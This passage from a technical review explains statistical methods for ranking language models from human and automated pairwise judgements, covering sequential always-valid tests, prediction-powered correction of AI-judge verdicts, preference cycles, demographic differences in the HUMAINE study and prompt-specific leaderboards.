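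Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good language models and checked the results 200 times. Standard methods for ranks should produce a false statement in at most 5% of runs, but they produced one in 30% to 51%. Their always-valid method produced one in 1.6%. The simulation used benchmark scores, but votes have the same problem. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated people choosing at random between two profiles, with a check after every ten respondents. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, even though they accounted for repeated choices by the same person. Always-valid p-values kept the false positive rate below 5%.

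Most of these methods work like a bet. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on A before each judgement. Suppose the money is multiplied by 1.2 when A wins and by 0.8 when B wins. If the true win rate is 50%, the average factor is 1, so the analyst can't expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every judgement, and stop and conclude that A is better once the money reaches 20 units, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

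To test in both directions, the analyst puts half the money on A and half on B. If A's true win rate is 60%, the total takes about 190 judgements on average to reach 20. A fixed-size study needs 263 for 90% power, but some sequential studies will run much longer than that. If A's win rate is only 55%, a bet of this size slowly loses money and may never detect the difference. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the bet is designed for a win rate of 80% but the true rate is 55%. Khosravi and Huo therefore average over several bet sizes, and others adjust the size using earlier judgements.

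An always-valid interval comes from placing such bets against every possible win rate, not just 50%, and dropping each rate whose bet reaches 20 units. There is at least a 95% probability that the interval contains the true win rate at every check. Always-valid intervals are wider than ordinary ones from the same number of judgements, and one standard type is at least 1.5 times as wide.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to human preferences. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks language models from votes as they arrive and uses a tournament-style method to choose the next comparisons. It tests every pair in both directions and corrects for the number of tests, so with 20 language models each bet has to reach 7,600 units instead of the 20 units needed for a single test. *Sample Efficient Ranking* combines betting with a sorting algorithm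 that decides which pairs to compare. For 46 language models on Arena, it used 9.7% of the available votes. Its ranking had 61.0% agreement with the votes, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley–Terry ranking that used all of them.

Always-valid methods do not correct for clustering. If one annotator with a strong preference for A supplies fifty judgements in a row, the bets stop being fair even when the population is evenly split. The analyst can treat each new annotator, rather than each judgement, as one round of betting.

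A simpler option is to stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this when the aim is to measure performance rather than test a hypothesis. For closely matched language models, narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side of the estimate takes about 385 independent judgements whichever model is ahead, so this rule doesn't favour stopping when one model is ahead by chance.

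*Knowing When to Stop* also argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid under any stopping rule. This is true of the posterior probabilities, given the prior, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives. In simulations of a fair coin in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026), a Bayesian test with repeated checks wrongly rejected fairness just over 20% of the time, while stopping only once the estimate was precise never led to a false rejection.

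### Adding automated verdicts

An automated judge, usually another language model, can compare thousands of responses cheaply, but its preferences may differ from people's. Prediction-powered estimation uses a smaller set of human judgements to correct for this difference. Suppose the automated judge prefers model A's response in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500, which people also judged, it prefers A's response in 59% and people do in 54%. The automated judge therefore overestimates the preference for A by 5 percentage points, and subtracting these from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 53%.

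The analyst can also give the automated verdicts a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat W = \bar z_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here z̄ₙ is the human win rate on the n comparisons that people judged, f̄ₙ is the automated win rate on the same comparisons, and f̄_N is the automated win rate on the other N. Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the automated judge. If the N comparisons come from the same population as the n, the correction removes the judge's bias on average for any fixed λ.

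If N is unlimited, f̄_N has no sampling error and the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,f)}{n}$$

The best weight is Cov(z,f)/Var(f), which reduces the variance to (1 − r²)Var(z)/n, where r is the correlation between human and automated verdicts. Suppose the human and automated verdicts each favour A half the time and agree on 80% of comparisons. Then r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the best weight is also 0.6, and the variance falls by 0.6² = 36%. A study that needed 1,051 human judgements would need 673. A weight of 1 would reduce the number needed by only 20%. With as many automated-only comparisons as human ones, even the best weight would reduce it by only 18%.

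An agreement rate of 80% is plausible but not guaranteed. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), automated verdicts matched human votes 68% of the time. With balanced outcomes, a 68% rate would reduce the number of human judgements needed by about 13% at the best weight, but a weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise than human judgements alone.

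Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, first used the method to produce ranges of possible ranks. They repeatedly sampled 6,336 Arena comparisons of 12 language models and gave their method the human verdicts on only 990. When they used GPT-4's verdicts alone, seven of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank than when they used all the human votes. With the human correction, only three did. The corrected ranks were also better than those from the 990 human votes alone when GPT-4 or Claude 3 was the judge, but not when the weaker GPT-3.5 was.

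The original method assumes that earlier votes don't affect which comparisons are chosen, but in arenas they do. Sargent and colleagues therefore reweight the human votes to account for how likely each pair was to be shown, as Chiang and colleagues did. In their main test, with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 prompts judged only by AI, adding the AI judgements cut the squared error of the scores by 35.6% and made the intervals 19% narrower. When the schedule favoured the leading language models, the original method's 90% intervals never contained the true difference for at least one pair, while the new method's contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair. The human votes were simulated with a reward model, whose choices may be easier for another AI system to predict than people's, so the gains with real voters could be smaller.

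Automated verdicts also can't replace a larger panel of annotators. They help average out differences between prompts and responses, but they contain no information about how the annotators in the study differ from everyone else. In the earlier example of seven annotators and 20 pairs, differences between annotators produce 60% of the variance, and automated verdicts would not reduce that part no matter how many are collected.

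## Can one score describe everyone's preferences?

One score can describe everyone's preferences only approximately. Giving each language model a single score ranks the models in one order, and the difference between two models' scores determines the predicted win rate between them. In Chatbot Arena votes, these predictions are typically off by about two percentage points, after allowing for sampling noise. A bigger limitation is that one score can hide differences in preferences between groups of people or kinds of prompt. Separate scores can reveal these differences, but each is based on fewer judgements, and some of the most striking reports of disagreement come from very small samples.

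### What an average can hide

Suppose half of all annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, and the other half prefer A only 20% of the time. A's overall win rate is 50%, so A and B get the same score, although the gap within each group is about 240 Elo points. The win rate would also be 50% if every annotator found A and B equally good. More judgements would narrow the interval around 50% without distinguishing these two cases. The analyst needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, or have several judgements from each person, to tell them apart.

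With three language models, groups can also produce a cycle. Here, three equally large groups each have a consistent order of preference:

| Group | Order of preference | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

If two thirds of annotators prefer model A to model B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, then Bradley–Terry scores fitted to equal numbers of judgements on each pair will predict a 50% win rate for every pair. The same two-thirds majorities could arise even if all the annotators agreed with each other, for example if they ranked the models A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest.

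If three annotators each put three responses in a random order, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this figure to show that cycles become likely as the number of responses grows. With 60 responses, the chance of a cycle is at least 68%. Real annotators agree much more than they would if they ranked at random, so cycles should be rarer in practice.

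One score can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 judgements, A beats C in 60 of 100, and B beats C in 88 of 100. A wins most judgements against each rival, but B has more total wins (128 to A's 120), so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first and implies that B beats A 53% of the time. Xing (2026) gives a similar example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* and suggests limited attention as a cause, since annotators may easily notice that B is better than C but often miss what makes A better than B.

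### Does one score fit real votes?

Xing used Chatbot Arena votes to test how well a single set of scores predicts observed win rates. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 of the 57,477 votes, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The 32 scores have 31 free differences, so the 74 win rates leave 43 degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

The usual likelihood-ratio statistic was 70.6, but it would average about 43 if the Bradley–Terry model were right. Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted scores, with the same number of votes on each pair, to find out how often chance alone would produce such a value, and got a p-value of 0.007. A second test measured the share of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. This was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulated data (p = 0.008).

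The misfit is small, however. After subtracting the loss expected from noise, Xing estimates that 0.0013 bits of information are lost per vote, equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in a typical win rate. The evidence for a misfit is also weaker if ties count as half-wins (p = 0.06). The simulated votes were independent, and a design effect of only 1.2 would raise the first p-value above 0.05, although voters on the site rarely see the same pair twice.

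Some competitions fit a single order much worse. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) tested a model that allows cycles, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. On matches of the video game StarCraft II, the model predicted 76.6% of results correctly, compared with 71.3% for the Bradley–Terry model. On tennis matches it did slightly worse (65.2% to 65.8%), so the extra flexibility doesn't always help.

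### Is an apparent cycle real?

A poor fit doesn't prove there is a cycle, as the example with 60, 60 and 88 wins shows. An observed cycle can also easily be noise. If three language models are equally good, the observed majorities will form a cycle about a quarter of the time. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a cycle in early Chatbot Arena votes among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy. But those votes cover 20 language models, which form 1,140 groups of three, so some cycles are likely to appear by chance.

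To establish a cycle, an analyst has to show that all three win rates are above 50%. With 100 decisive judgements per pair, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 59 wins in each. An analyst who found the cycle by searching many groups of three language models should test those three again on new judgements. The evidence for majority cycles in human judgements of language models is still weak.

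Failing to find a cycle doesn't prove that there is none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, developed a test that can provide evidence for weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The test starts from the hypothesis that this rule fails somewhere, and rejects it at the 5% level if a statistic exceeds 4.23.

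Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 judgements, and B beats C in 60 of 100. If A also beats C in 69 of 100, the statistic is 8.1, which supports a consistent order. If A beats C in only 55, the statistic is 1.0, and at the same win rates it would take about 425 judgements per pair to confirm the order. The test requires the same number of judgements on every pair, so it suits a planned panel better than a public platform.

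### Differences between groups of people

Petrova and colleagues designed their paid study, HUMAINE, to measure how preferences differ between groups. Their quotas for age, ethnicity and politics defined 22 groups, each with its own tournament. An algorithm chose pairs of language models whose results were hard to predict. Participants sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then compared them on four specific qualities and named an overall winner. The final dataset has 119,890 judgements on 28 models, from about 24,000 conversations.

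The statistical model gives language model i a score that depends on who is judging:

$$s_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}\right)$$

Here θ_i is the baseline score, and each u is an adjustment for one of the participant's groups. The differences between these scores go into a version of Davidson's model, with a separate tie parameter for each question. The fit partially pools the adjustments.

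Petrova and colleagues then reweighted the results to match census data. Suppose A's win rate over B is 70% among people under 35 and 45% among everyone else. A sample with equal numbers of each gives A 57.5%, but if only 30% of the population is under 35, the reweighted figure is 52.5%. HUMAINE reweights score adjustments instead of win rates, but the principle is the same. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the groups, but not differences between participants and other people in the same group. If older people who take paid online studies like chatbots more than other older people do, the reweighted scores will still be biased.

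Language models' rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the UK, Magistral Medium ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so noise probably caused some of these shifts. But noise would affect political and ethnic groups too, so it is unlikely to fully explain why the shifts were larger for age.

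First place was more stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall and came first on all five questions. Prolific, the recruitment company that ran the study, said in *HUMAINE*, a post about an earlier release, that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

The high tie rate for trust, ethics and safety (65%, compared with 10% for the overall winner) makes the scores on that question less precise. Petrova and colleagues suggest that conversations on topics participants choose themselves seldom reveal differences in safety.

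The statistical model also assumes that group effects add up, so that being over 55 shifts preferences equally for Democrats and Republicans. To check this, the researchers looked at tie rates for pairs of characteristics. If group effects only added up, they would explain all of the variation, but combinations of characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of it. Some of the larger figures came from tiny groups (one had 26 observations), and tie rates are only an indirect test of whether preferences add up.

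### The cost of smaller samples

Each HUMAINE group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per language model. If the researchers had scored each group separately, a typical score would have had a standard error of 25 to 30 Elo points. When a group's real preference differs from the average by less than that, the overall score usually estimates it better than the group's own score does. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two scores that works best when groups differ only moderately.

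The problem is much worse for individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* ranked language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena voters. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 under Elo updating and only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail to capture most people's preferences.

But these voters had an average of 59 prompts each, for up to 20 language models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a voter's comparisons. Its score would have a standard error of around 136 Elo points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, noise would reduce the average correlation to about 0.6 even if everyone had identical tastes. The Bradley–Terry and Elo methods used the same votes, so the tenfold difference between their correlations suggests an estimation problem. With so few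 votes, many Bradley–Terry scores have no finite best estimate, whereas Elo updating starts every model at 1000 and changes its score gradually.

### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the overall ranking with a small set of rankings. They fitted separate Bradley–Terry scores to votes grouped by language, language family, type of task and combinations of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes. Including the overall ranking, this gave 389 rankings of 52 language models. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the model that won a high enough predicted chance of winning. An algorithm then built the small set by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most votes not yet covered.

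The overall ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of votes. With a somewhat lower threshold, that share rose to 21%, while at least one of the five chosen rankings met the lower threshold in more than 96% of votes.

This result is much weaker than it sounds, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Suppose voters choose between A and B by tossing a coin. One ranking that strongly favours A and another that strongly favours B would together cover every vote, even though nobody has a preference. The researchers also measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings. In a fairer test, they would choose one ranking for each prompt in advance, for example based on the prompt's language, and use it to predict new votes.

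Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair of language models. This would happen if the more popular model in each pair won 64% of the time, so it isn't evidence of groups with conflicting tastes.

Their stronger evidence is that scores are more spread out when votes are grouped by language than when they are grouped at random. But small groups can produce widely spread scores by chance, so this comparison is convincing only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. A group of 50 votes has fewer votes than there are models to rank. Among Italian creative-writing prompts, the researchers found four models that had been compared only in two separate pairs, yet the software ranked all four.

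### A separate leaderboard for each prompt

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) made much more specific predictions without dividing up the votes. They replaced the output layer of a small language model so that the model takes a prompt and produces a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 language models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes. Similar prompts lead to similar scores, so votes on one database question help predict the result on another.

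The usual method needs far more data. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve SQL, so Arena would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total to get that many.

The predictions were tested on 41,507 votes kept out of training. They improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as that leaderboard improved on coin tossing. Because the votes were new to the system, this result is better evidence of real differences between prompts than coverage of old votes.

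They also built routers, which send each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score, and entered four of them on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. All four beat the best single model available to them, Gemini-exp-1206. The top router scored 1389 to Gemini's 1364, which implies that it wins 53.6% of the time against Gemini. Picking the best of four routers probably exaggerates this lead a little, especially since the top router unexpectedly beat two larger versions. The lead was bigger, at 51 points, when each system was scored on its weakest category.

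An analyst can also use prompt-level scores to calculate a leaderboard for a particular user or company. The analyst averages the predicted win rates over that user's prompts, then fits one set of scores to the averages. In tests on Chinese and mathematics prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to approximate the leaderboard based on actual votes in that category. The method needs no new votes, but it depends on how well the original voters represent the user.

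### The case for a single average

The win rate W, defined in the first section, is meaningful even when annotators disagree. A language model's average win rate against a fixed list of opponents is also meaningful when preferences form cycles. HUMAINE's main score is of this kind. It is the expected number of points a model would get from playing each of the other 27 models once, with half a point for a tie.

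A Bradley–Terry ranking also has a clear meaning even when the scores predict individual pairs badly, because it matches the order of average win rates if all pairs are weighted equally. In the example with 60, 60 and 88 wins, B ranks first with an average win rate of 64% to A's 60%, even though A wins both of its direct contests.

A company that has to offer all its customers the same language model needs an average of preferences, ideally across its own customers and their prompts. It can still check whether that average hides a group that the chosen model serves badly. If it defines the groups before looking at the results, it avoids singling out whichever small group happens to differ most.

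Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much people would gain if they didn't all get the same language model. Their baseline gave everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing the best of ten models' responses by prompt alone would beat this 54% of the time, and choosing by both prompt and user would beat it 65% of the time. These are again predictions from their statistical model, which infers how much tastes vary without linking votes by the same person. Both figures also assume that the system has all ten responses to choose from, which are expensive to generate. If it had to choose a language model before seeing the responses, the 65% would fall to 54%.
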